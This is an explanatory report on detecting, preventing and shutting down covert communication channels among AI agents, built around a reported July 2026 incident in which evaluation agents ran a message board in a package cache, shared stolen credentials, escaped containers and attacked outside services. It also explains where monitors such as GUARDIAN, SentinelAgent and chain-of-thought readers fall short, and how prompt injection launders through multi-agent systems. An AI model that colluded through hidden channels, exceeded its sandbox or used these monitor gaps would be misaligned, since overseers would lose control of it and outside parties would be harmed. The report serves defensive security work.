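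This kind of rule could have caught the July board very early. The agent that started it made test folders in the cache about seven hours before it thought of using them for messages. None of the three automated alerts that OpenAI describes was designed to detect communication. A port sweep, a server failure and odd identity requests triggered them, all side effects of the agents' activity. The server failure came more than seven weeks after the first message.

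Another possible signal is a low share of ordinary package use in a cache. METR examined the part of the cache that held the main July board and found about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. In a sample of the rest, fewer than 5% looked like ordinary package use. More than 90% came from agents trying to cheat on security tasks, mostly by using the cache to reach web addresses or move data. An operator could therefore sample a few hundred cache entries each day and check how many correspond to real packages. This would take little effort, and nobody would need to know what a message looks like.

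The 5% figure comes from an initial inspection of a sample that an AI model selected. It also describes the cache on July 20, twelve days after the board began, and ordinary use may have made up a much larger share at the start. If a cache held 100,000 ordinary entries, adding the 1,188 messages that agents posted in the July board's first three hours would make only 1.2% of its entries unusual, so an alarm set at 5% would not go off. A daily sample is better for noticing heavy misuse that the rules did not anticipate, but to catch a first note, a rule about types of request works better.

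Logs are less useful when the agents' actions look normal. If the coding agent adopts a plotting library because it saw the database agent's download, the mirror records two ordinary installations. Logs also need to show which agent acted. Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents used the same credential for the cache, so the log could not show which of them had written a note. When agents communicate through a site that someone else owns, such as GitHub, the operator has logs only of its own agents' traffic.

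### Message content

Staff can learn far more by reading the messages, once they know where the messages are. METR sorted about 93% of the board's entries by type using text patterns alone. A scanner for passwords and keys might have caught the Hugging Face credentials that an agent posted at 09:41 on July 10, if they were in a recognizable form. The agent posted them about 19 hours before a Hugging Face server first disclosed its own files.

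But a search finds only what it is set up to look for. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as the vulnerabilities the agents used. It later searched for the board's location together with "zz", the prefix the agents put on their messages, and found 1,196. This second search was very simple, but it required knowing the prefix, and it would have missed the notes that agents left elsewhere in the cache as labels or invented page names.

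The messages were also hard for outsiders to understand. The first one on the main July board was a task number and a few words in capitals. METR thought it would be difficult to follow out of context, yet agents often understood such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A human reader, or a monitor that has not seen the task, has to reconstruct the context.

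Agents can also make content unreadable. OpenAI says that during the attack, one agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. A scanner could have detected that the data was unreadable, but such data is common on a site full of compressed files.

### The pattern of interactions

Staff can sometimes infer from agents' behavior that they are communicating, even without finding any messages. On July 11, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents turned their attention to the same outside company within hours. Copies of a model often act alike when they face the same obstacle, so this would not have proved that the agents were in contact, but it would have been a good reason to check.

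Some researchers have tried to automate this with detectors that represent agents and their exchanges as a graph. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes one for agents that debate a question over several rounds. For every round, the graph has a point for each agent that holds a numerical summary of its answer, and arrows show whose previous answers the agent read. A neural network compresses the graph and tries to rebuild it. Answers and connections that fit the usual pattern are easy to rebuild, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. The system removes the agent with the highest error score before the next round.

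The network learns from earlier rounds of the debate and needs no labelled examples of faults. It minimizes a rebuilding error with two parts:

L = α × L_answers + (1 − α) × L_arrows

L_answers is the average squared difference between the real and rebuilt summaries, and L_arrows measures mistakes about which agents are connected. Another term limits how much information the compressed graph keeps. The system worked best with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so both parts contributed.

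With four agents running GPT-3.5-turbo, the detection rate averaged 80% and ranged from 67% to 95%, depending on the questions and the type of fault. Zhou and colleagues scored each round by whether the removed agent was faulty, and gave early rounds more weight. The rate therefore describes how often removals were correct, not the share of faulty agents caught. On mathematics questions where agents spread invented facts, the group's accuracy was 56%, compared with 35% in an ordinary debate. The tests covered invented facts and deliberately inserted errors, but no hidden channels.

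*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a system's design instead. Its monitor reads the descriptions of the agents and tools and draws a graph of every permitted interaction. A language model then proposes normal and dangerous routes through the graph, and security experts correct them. While the agents work, software hooks record their messages and tool calls. AI models check these for prompt injection and other problems, and the monitor compares sequences of steps with the dangerous routes. If a route matches but every step seemed harmless, the monitor repeats the checks with a stricter setting. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person.

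He and colleagues tried this on two systems. In an email assistant, the monitor detected one message that got the assistant to forward a malicious link and another that got it to reveal the user's schedule. In Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system from Microsoft, it detected a file containing instructions that led the agents to upload private data. The researchers chose these attacks for demonstration and gave no detection or false-alarm rates. They also considered treating every departure from the expected routes as a possible attack, but decided this would cause too many false alarms. That is a serious problem for finding undeclared channels, which always depart from the expected routes.

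Much of SentinelAgent's graph therefore has to be specified in advance. Its hooks can add interactions missing from the design, but only where someone has installed a hook. If it monitored the office, it might record the coding agent writing to the mirror and the database agent reading from it later. These would appear as two separate tool calls unless someone had declared the mirror to be shared memory. The SentinelAgent paper does this for Magentic-One's ledger, a store that all its agents use.

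GUARDIAN does not need a list of normal routes, but it has a similar limitation. The arrows in its graph represent only the messages that the debate software delivers, so a note left in a package cache would not appear. If the note changed an agent's answer, GUARDIAN might flag the answer without showing where the change came from. OpenAI's evaluation would have been even harder for either detector because the agents worked in separate runs, and a graph of one run would not have included the agents in the others.

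An operator could get around this by building the graph from the access logs of every shared service. The software would draw an arrow between two agents whenever one reads an entry that the other created and that is not a real package. The operator would not have to guess which service the agents will misuse, but would need a complete list of shared services and a separate identity for each agent, which OpenAI's shared credential did not provide.

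The monitor also has to be trustworthy. He et al. assume that attackers cannot compromise their monitor, though they acknowledge that hostile text might mislead the language model inside it. On July 19, agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Having those credentials doesn't mean the agents disabled the sensors, but an operator can't safely assume that its monitors are out of the agents' reach.

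### Agents' written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, can reveal what an agent intends before it acts. For example, before the agent that started the main July board sent its first message, it wrote in its reasoning, "Could communicate via cache names!" Another agent that discovered the board called it "a covert mailbox among agents", according to METR. Even a simple monitor could have noticed either remark.

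OpenAI already had monitors of this kind, but they focused on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research workloads. The company is now extending them to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI says that if its current system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

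This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but it is a judgment in hindsight, because OpenAI developed the present system after its investigators had learned what to look for. OpenAI did not say how many harmless runs the system would have flagged. A day's warning might also have come too late to protect everyone. The Hugging Face breach began at about 04:38 on July 11, and a page exactly a day earlier would have come 20 hours after agents started running code in a customer's program on Modal's servers. Staff would then have had to act on the warning, which they did not do in June.

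OpenAI also tested auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run OpenAI tested. It could stop an agent from breaking into a server, but it might not flag a new folder with a question in its name.

A monitor can also misjudge what it reads. One of METR's AI analysts glossed over an agent's submission of malicious code to Hugging Face. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission. A monitor that reasons this way would let agents authorize one another's misconduct through the channel it is supposed to detect.

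A monitor that reads agents' reasoning can miss channels that involve no suspicious reasoning, such as those that begin with an agent's note to itself. In other cases, the operator cannot read the outside agent's reasoning, as when the office's mail agent deals with a courier's agent. Newer models can also make these monitors less effective, for example by leaving more of their reasoning unwritten or wording it in ways a monitor overlooks.

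The timing of the July board gives a rough comparison of how early each kind of evidence was available:

| Evidence | Earliest trace of the main July board | Approximate time before the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | An agent considers exploiting the cache, shortly before making test folders | 61 hours |
| Infrastructure logs | The first test folder | 61 hours |
| Message content | The first message | 54 hours |
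| Pattern of interactions | 53 agents have posted | 51 hours |

The two earliest traces would have shown only that an agent was probing the cache to cheat. Staff could not have known that agents were communicating until about seven hours later, but that still left more than two days.

### Decoys

A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password or a server with no real function, that alerts staff when something accesses it. No legitimate task requires it, so false alarms should be rare. OpenAI lists "deception-based tripwires" among the measures it is adding, along with automated tests of its controls, but gives no results for them.

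The office manager could leave a fake administrator password in a file on the mirror. A login attempt with it would mean that someone, perhaps an agent, had been looking for access they didn't need. OpenAI's agents collected real credentials and shared them freely, so they would probably have collected a fake one too. But the password would have detected their search for access and could still have missed the board, because an agent only needed to create a folder to start it.

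The manager could detect communication more directly with a different decoy, a unique, worthless password placed in each sandbox. If the coding agent's password turned up in traffic from the database agent's sandbox, information must have passed between them, even if nobody knew the route. This method would not detect anything else the agents exchanged.

Planting a fake message and waiting for replies is riskier, because the decoy could start the behavior it is meant to detect. In Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment, a planted note was enough to get some models to start posting. Decoys are therefore useful for testing a model before deployment, but a poor choice for a system that handles real customers' records.

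### How many alerts would be false

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if few agents use undeclared channels. Suppose an operator launches 100,000 runs and 1% of them use such a channel. The detector catches 95% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- True alerts: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- False alerts: 99,000 × 0.01 = 990

Slightly more than half of the 1,940 alerts are false. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take staff 485 hours. If only 0.1% of runs used a channel, there would be 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so about nine in ten would be false. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones.

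A second check on the flagged runs could help a lot. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were unrelated, about 903 true alerts and 10 false ones would remain. In practice, the two checks would often be wrong about the same runs. For example, an agent stuck on an impossible task may make strange requests to the package cache and also write alarming things in its reasoning, without communicating with anyone.

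For a large message board, the operator can use a much stricter detector, because finding one participant is enough to find the board. Suppose the detector catches 10% of the runs that use a channel and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others. Among the 100,000 runs, it would produce 100 true alerts and about 10 false ones. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing all 53 agents that posted in the July board's first three hours would be 0.9⁵³, or about 0.4%. The real chance would be higher, because a detector that misses one copy of a model is likely to miss others.

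The same detector would miss a channel between two agents 81% of the time (0.9²). An office manager worried about the database agent passing customer records to one other agent can either review far more false alarms or remove the mirror the two agents share.

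## Preventing new channels and limiting what they reach

The office manager could remove the package mirror, but then neither the coding agent nor the charting scripts could install software. Most preventive measures involve a similar choice, because agents usually need the same connection for their work that they could use as a channel. The measures below are ordered from the shared medium outward to the agent's login, its sandbox and the surrounding network.

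### The shared service

An agent can leave a message on the mirror only if it can change something there that another agent can observe. Making the mirror read-only removes the arrows from the agents to the mirror but keeps the arrows back, which the agents need to get software.

Even an agent that only installs packages can write to an ordinary caching mirror, because the mirror stores whatever the agent requests. Each request can therefore change what the next agent sees. To make the mirror read-only, the operator has to fill it in advance and have it ignore requests for anything else. If a coding agent then needs a library that isn't there, it has to wait for a person to add it.

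The operator can instead give each run its own copy of the mirror and delete the copy afterward. The agent can write anything to its copy, but no other agent can read it. This takes more storage, and runs are slower because agents can't reuse each other's downloads. Whoever fixes a security flaw in the mirror also has to fix it in every copy.

OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, but agents still used it to communicate. On July 20 the company blocked research sandboxes from reaching Artifactory, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment. Under the new design, high-risk workloads may still use a service that fetches and caches web content. OpenAI does not explain whether different runs share that cache. If they do, and one agent's requests change what another can see, agents could also use the cache to pass messages.

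### Separate credentials

Giving each agent its own credential lets the operator revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest, though it does not remove any access by itself. With a shared credential, every agent gets any permission that one of them needs. Separate credentials also let the operator see in the logs which agent wrote what.

OpenAI took away a shared credential during the July rebuild, which is a different step from issuing separate ones. On July 9, the rebuilt server issued anonymous users access tokens that were valid for a year. If the tokens had expired at the end of a run, later agents could not have used them.

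Agents can also give their credentials to one another, as they did on the July board. To prevent this, the server has to check that each request comes from the sandbox to which it issued the credential. Administrators take on most of the extra work and need software to issue and cancel thousands of credentials. An agent may stall if its credential expires during a long task.

### Virtual-machine sandboxes

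Containers on the same computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, while each virtual machine has its own. Putting each agent in its own virtual machine therefore removes a possible route through the host computer to other agents. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to get out of a container and take control of the machine running it. The next day, the company required lightweight virtual machines for all its research sandboxes. Virtual machines generally start more slowly and use more memory than containers, which adds up over tens of thousands of runs.

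A virtual machine does not block connections that the operator permits. AISI ran its July evaluation in virtual machines, and no agent tried to break out of them. The agents left their messages on GitHub, which they could reach through the open internet connection.

### Two layers of network limits

On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it. It then got out by exploiting Artifactory, which had its own internet connection. The controls worked at first because they were outside the machine the agent controlled, but they did not cover Artifactory.

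OpenAI now describes two separate layers for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one across the wider cluster of computers. It is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. It is adding these controls in response to another event on July 19, when agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

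The second layer protects against flaws and mistakes in the first, but not against a dangerous exception that both contain. If an attack gets past each layer 1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, it gets past both once in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01). But both layers have to allow the connections that agents need for their work, so an attack through a permitted package cache passes both every time, however carefully engineers built them. The second layer should hinder little legitimate work, though engineers have to keep two sets of rules consistent.

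### Short lists of permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations stops an agent from connecting directly to any other site. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges, the simulated networks where the July incident happened. Staff will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

A list of allowed site names may still be too permissive. GitHub distributes many of the tools that AISI's agents needed, but it also lets anyone with an account post messages. The operator could download the tools in advance, or allow agents to read from the site but not write to it. Public relay services are a bigger problem because they fetch web pages on a user's behalf, so adding just one to the list would give agents access to much of the web again. OpenAI's agents used such services in July.

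Short lists also make security tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, so an agent that cannot look anything up may seem less dangerous than it is.

### What is done and what is planned

OpenAI puts most of its measures under the heading "Changes made", but describes several of them as work still in progress:

| Organization | Change | Status when announced |
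|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removing Artifactory from research sandboxes | Done |
| OpenAI | Requiring virtual machines for research sandboxes | Done |
| OpenAI | Deleting private network links between sandboxes and the web-access service | Done |
| OpenAI | Limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations | In progress |
| OpenAI | Isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services | In progress |
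| OpenAI | Using its own models to attack its controls regularly | In development |
| AISI | Detailed network controls in other evaluations | In place before the incident |
| AISI | Detailed network controls in cyber ranges | In progress |
| AISI | Requiring a justification for internet access | Announced |

The table relies on the two organizations' own accounts.

### Dividing 1,200 agents into cells

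An operator who can't remove every shared service can limit how many agents use each one. If 1,200 agents share one medium, they form 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 ordered pairs of sender and recipient. Splitting them into 12 sealed cells of 100, with a separate medium for each cell, leaves 12 × 100 × 99 = 118,800 pairs, or about 8% of the original number. In general, dividing agents into m equal cells leaves slightly less than 1/m of the pairs.

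| Cells | Agents per cell | Ordered pairs | Share of undivided total | Copies of each service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,438,800 | 100% | 1 |
| 12 | 100 | 118,800 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 120 | 10 | 10,800 | 0.8% | 120 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1,200 |

Dividing agents into cells limits how many can read a message board, but does not make any agent less likely to start one. If 20% of readers act on a malicious post, the post affects about 20 agents in a cell of 100, compared with about 240 in the undivided group. Agents in different cells may still make the same discovery independently. Division also prevents agents in different cells from helping one another with legitimate work, and the operator has to run and repair more copies of every service.

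One service that all the cells can write to and read from restores all 1,438,800 pairs, even if only some agents can use it directly. Suppose one agent in each of the 12 cells can use a common scheduling service. Those 12 agents need only 24 access rights between them, and the other agents can reach them through their cells' own media. Information can then pass from any agent to any other, so the 24 rights restore 1,320,000 pairs.

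The direction of access matters too. A log store that receives records from all the cells adds no pairs if no agent can read it. But if the agents in one cell can read it, each of the other 1,100 agents can reach those 100, which adds 110,000 pairs. Before sealing the cells, an operator therefore has to check the services that people tend to overlook, such as login servers, schedulers, scoring systems and package caches.

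OpenAI's July evaluation was supposed to match the last row of the table, but the package cache connected all the cells.

### Delegation with proof of authority

The office's mail agent has to ask the database agent about orders, so the manager can't remove the channel between them. Authenticated delegation limits what the mail agent can do through that channel by requiring it to prove whose authority it is using and for what.

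Suppose a customer asks about order 5120. The mail agent contacts a token server, which checks that the order belongs to the customer and issues a signed token. The token allows the mail agent to read order 5120 on the customer's behalf for ten minutes. The mail agent attaches the token to its query, and the database checks the signature, order number and expiry time before it releases anything. If a prompt injection then tells the mail agent to get twenty other customers' addresses, the database refuses because the token does not cover them. An agent that passes the task on can request a narrower token but not a broader one.

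Parts of this already exist. SPIFFE is a standard for giving running programs a verifiable identity, and OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange is a standard for trading one token for another. Steinder and Franke consider both good starting points, but neither accounts for what an agent is trying to do or what data it has already read. They say full authorization would need to account for these while the agent runs, and that no standard system does. An agent with an unexpected but legitimate request would also have to wait until somebody wrote a rule for it.

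In the ServiceNow attack, an ordinary user's ticket misled an administrator's agents. Delegation tokens might not have prevented this, because a token issued in the administrator's name could have been valid. It would have identified the administrator as the source of the agents' authority without showing that another user's text had prompted them to act.

### Keeping sensitive agents away from the router

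The operator can also prevent any model from selecting a sensitive agent. Suppose the office has a router, a model that reads each request and picks an agent to handle it. If the manager removes the database agent from the router's choices, a cleverly worded request can no longer make the router call it. Order lookups could instead go through a fixed form that accepts only an order number.

This follows a broader recommendation by Wibowo and Polyzos to use conventional algorithms for predictable tasks, so that attackers have fewer model calls to exploit. The drawback is that a person has to handle any question that does not fit the form.

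Even without a direct connection to the database agent, the router can still reach it through any agent that the router is allowed to call and that can call the database agent. The manager has to check every path to the database agent, including paths through shared folders and caches.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow rules address the problem that delegation does not solve. They track where each piece of data came from and restrict what agents can do with it.

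CaMeL applies this idea to a single agent by dividing its work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. Other software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a rule. If the manager asks for a summary of today's bug reports, a malicious report can distort the summary but cannot add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger.

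The protection can fail when several such agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues connected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. They planted a malicious instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their original programs. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

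The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents that call one another as tools, if at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely use a tool's results in later requests.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, separates each request into an instruction and a set of data values. It rejects any instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output. The notification agent's privileged model would receive an instruction to send a value called "summary", but not the text itself. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

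In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe CaMeL's performance on an earlier single-agent benchmark as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, so the loss in performance seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the model.

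The 12.9% average also comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without protection, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test, so the test cannot show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed against it.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, labels data instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one label for confidentiality and another for integrity, meaning whether the data comes from a trusted source. When an agent combines data, the result keeps all the restrictions on the original data. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Before an important action, FIDES checks the labels against the operator's rules.

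An agent that reads one untrusted email could lose permission to do almost anything afterward. To avoid this, FIDES can hide the text from the main model and have a quarantined model extract an answer in a fixed format, such as a date.

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the benchmark. With the rules off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. With the rules on, FIDES running GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks than a basic design running the same model, and the gain was 16% with OpenAI's o1. The basic design probably loses more tasks because it has fewer ways to continue safely after reading untrusted data. These tests used single agents and models that are now old.

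Both systems were designed mainly to stop outsiders from misleading an agent, but the agents that opened OpenAI's message boards were following their own plans, and CaMeL trusts the privileged model's plan. Confidentiality labels could still help, because they restrict where data can go whatever the agent's reason for moving it. In the office, a rule could stop the database agent from saving customer records on a mirror that the price agent can read, whether an attack or a crashed script led it to try.

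The labels work only where the software can follow the data. If a shell command processes a mixture of files, the software may have to give the whole output the strictest label, which could block harmless work. Costa and colleagues also guarantee only explicit secrecy, which covers data that an agent copies into an action but not what an observer could infer from its choice of action. An agent could still signal through the order in which it installs harmless packages.

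### Rules for agents that do not exist yet

A Kubernetes rule that lets only programs labelled "mail" connect to programs labelled "database" also applies to programs that start later, as long as they have the right label. When an orchestrator creates a sub-agent that nobody anticipated, it is hard to decide which label to give it.

Suppose the office's orchestrator creates a sub-agent to compare two couriers' delivery times. If the sub-agent has no label, a default-deny policy stops it from doing its job. If it inherits the mail agent's label, it can also contact the database, which it doesn't need. If the orchestrator chooses the label, a model's output determines what the sub-agent may reach.

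The manager wants a rule such as "no sub-agent that has read a stranger's email may contact the database". Whether this rule applies to a sub-agent can change while it runs, but a Kubernetes network policy is based only on labels and connections, not on what an agent has read or why the orchestrator created it. Steinder and Franke expect that engineers can extend existing identity and permission systems fairly soon, but that controlling communication between changing groups of agents will require new engineering.

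Until then, an operator can apply Lampson's transitivity rule by having trusted software give each sub-agent a subset of its parent's connections and block it from adding others. This is safer than letting the orchestrator choose those connections, but an agent then can't delegate a task to a specialist that needs access the agent lacks.

### Instructions and training

Instructions and training don't close channels, but are meant to make agents less likely to misuse them. They are a separate layer of defense because they can still help when an agent finds a hole in its sandbox. In Axios' report on containment, Ajeya Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will keep getting better at finding holes. But AISI warns that good containment should not rely on a model choosing to respect its limits. Together, these warnings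 are good reasons to use both layers and not to neglect one because the other is working.

Instructions take little effort to write, but evaluators have not always used them. AISI did not tell its agents to avoid social engineering or to limit how they used the open internet. It says it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary for models with alignment training.

After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the company's production scaffolding and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold, compared with the simpler prompts it uses to evaluate research models. The production prompt tells agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

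The result is encouraging, but OpenAI does not give the underlying rates or the number of runs. It attributes the result to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to Codex's in another. It also changed the scaffolding and the prompt together, so the test cannot show how much each contributed.

The test measured attacks on infrastructure, not communication. An agent might obey an instruction to leave other systems alone and still post a note in a package cache it is allowed to use. The test also does not show what agents would do after days of reading messages from hundreds of others that have already broken the rules. In AISI's replay of the GitHub attack, an instruction not to attack reduced the attack rate only about eightfold. The model and the situation were different, but the result suggests that a hundredfold reduction may not be typical.

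Even a hundredfold reduction in attacks may leave too many in a large evaluation. If 600 of 30,000 agents would otherwise attack infrastructure, about six still would, and a single agent supplied the July board with working Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI also plans more training and testing on interactions between agents, to make them robust to manipulation over "non-verified channels", but it has not published results. The training could make agents less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, which would reduce the spread of an attack. It might not stop them from leaving the first note, because an agent can distrust other agents' messages and still ask for their help. Researchers would need to test the two behaviors separately.

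### The multi-agent security tax

An agent that distrusts messages may also refuse legitimate requests from other agents, a loss of cooperation that researchers call the multi-agent security tax. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. An attacker gave one agent a malicious instruction that could lead the group to cause an explosion. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless requests.

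They compared two kinds of defense. One was an instruction to be wary of suspicious messages. The other was a "vaccine", a false memory of having refused an unrelated malicious request. Each came in a version that also encouraged the agent to act against the spread of malicious instructions. The table gives averages for five OpenAI models:

| Defense | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
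|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be wary and resist the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but greatly reduced cooperation. With one version of GPT-4o, the stronger instruction prevented every explosion but cut acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. The vaccines barely reduced cooperation on average, so the size of the loss depends on the defense. Neither approach worked for every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo caused more explosions with the instructions than without them, and the simpler vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini.

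These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers used one laboratory and 12 fairly simple malicious prompts. Accepting strange requests is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, since an operator may want agents to refuse some of them. But the experiment shows why a security test should include legitimate requests. For example, the Claude Fable 5.1 agents that distrusted the planted note from "Agent 006" might also ignore a real colleague's request for help.

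More recent results do not show a consistent trade-off between security and performance. When Hagag and colleagues varied the roles, connections and memory of GPT-4o agents working in a browser, the agents completed between 81% and 98% of legitimate tasks and between 3% and 38% of a malicious user's tasks. An operator may therefore find a safer arrangement that performs nearly as well, but can't identify it from performance scores alone. Sharing less information did not always make the agents safer. Letting them see one another's full history made them slightly more vulnerable in four of six comparisons, but safer in one and no different in the other.

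## Shutting a channel down once it is in use

OpenAI wiped out its agents' first message board on July 5 and 6, 2026, when it replaced the package server that agents had broken into. Agents were communicating through the new server less than three days after it started.

### What the July repair left in place

After the outage of July 4, OpenAI took Artifactory offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The replacement server started at 01:16 UTC on July 6. At 12:56 that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI also reported to JFrog the flaw that had made agents administrators. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

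Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached a public website through the new server. At 16:01, about 63 hours after the server started, an agent created the first test folder of what became the July board.

| What OpenAI removed | What remained |
|---|---|
| The old server and its messages | One server that all the sandboxes shared |
| The shared credential, which let agents write files | Permission to create folders in a cache |
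| The known route to administrator access | Flaws that nobody had found yet |
| The agents' accounts and added software | Tasks that no model had solved, and a model trained while the first board was running |

Everything in the left column was specific to how agents had used the first server. They could start again without any of it because they still had a medium that one agent could change and another could read. The agent that started the new board could not have read the old messages. It may have learned the habit in training or worked out the idea itself, and the records are not enough to tell which.

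*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the year's incidents at several companies and finds that OpenAI restarted its evaluations before recognizing the connection between the agents' communication and their repeated attempts to get past its controls. If OpenAI had recognized that connection first, a check for new channels would have been an obvious condition for restarting.

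### Keys that outlast a clean-up

Deleting an intruder's account does not help while the intruder still has the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator credentials. The operator has to replace the key as well.

On July 19, agents running a different model used signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the cache. This was probably the key stolen on July 13. If so, agents left it there a week after the rebuild, so the rebuild could not have removed it.

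OpenAI also found that an earlier run had sent a signing key to an outside site. Emptying the cache would not have removed that copy, but replacing the key makes every copy useless.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing the affected object and repairing its descendants. In early July, OpenAI blocked a flaw and replaced a server. The research model was a descendant of the first board in this sense, because the model's training had overlapped with the board. OpenAI put the model back into use on July 7.

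### The shutdown of July 19 and 20

The alert that led staff to end the evaluations came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and they began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine running Artifactory, and created another administrator account.

By July 20, OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs. Early that day, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. OpenAI also initially cut all outbound access from the research sandboxes, reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage.

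The main July board had carried nearly all the messages the agents sent through Artifactory, so most of the 311 repositories had probably carried very few. But if responders had disabled only the busiest, the agents could have used any of the others as their next board.

Withdrawing the models took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. It later found one more version in light use and shut it down on July 29. These steps dealt with behavior that repairing servers could not remove, but only in one family of models, and the agents that used the leftover key on July 19 ran on a model from a different family.

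AISI's response was much faster. On the morning of July 28, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI says staff ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert, and switched off internal access to the most capable models.

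AISI had an easier job because it had 122 runs to deal with, rather than tens of thousands of agents, and none of its agents had attacked AISI's systems. But its staff also stopped all related evaluations as soon as they saw that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real project, whereas OpenAI's staff had confirmed in June that a message board existed and let the run continue. By the time of the alerts, AISI's agents had already been acting outside their task since July 25, and OpenAI's had already been using the second board for 11 days.

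### An order of action

These cases suggest an order for shutting down a channel, in which each step keeps agents or their leftovers from undoing the next:

1. Stop the agents. If responders close the medium first, agents that are still running can look for another, and in July they were already using several. When a large group of them stopped at once on July 12, the attack on Hugging Face faded even though the board was still open.
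2. Cut the medium. Programs can keep running after the agents that wrote them have stopped. On Hugging Face's servers, one such program checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds.
3. Revoke credentials and replace signing keys. If responders do this while agents can still use the medium, agents may share the replacements too. Responders also have to look for accounts that agents made with the old credentials. On June 26, agents created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes of gaining access.
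4. Preserve the evidence. Responders need to copy files before deleting them. Files preserved from an outside storage account helped OpenAI connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.
5. Remove the leftovers. If responders restart first, new agents may find them, as on July 19. The preserved copy contains the same keys, so it has to be somewhere agents cannot read.
6. Test, then restart. Otherwise, the first agents to run will carry out the test themselves.

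Responders should sometimes depart from this order. If agents have stolen another company's credentials, that company needs to know at once. If data is leaving the network, blocking the connection may be quicker than finding the agent responsible. Different teams can also work on separate steps at the same time.

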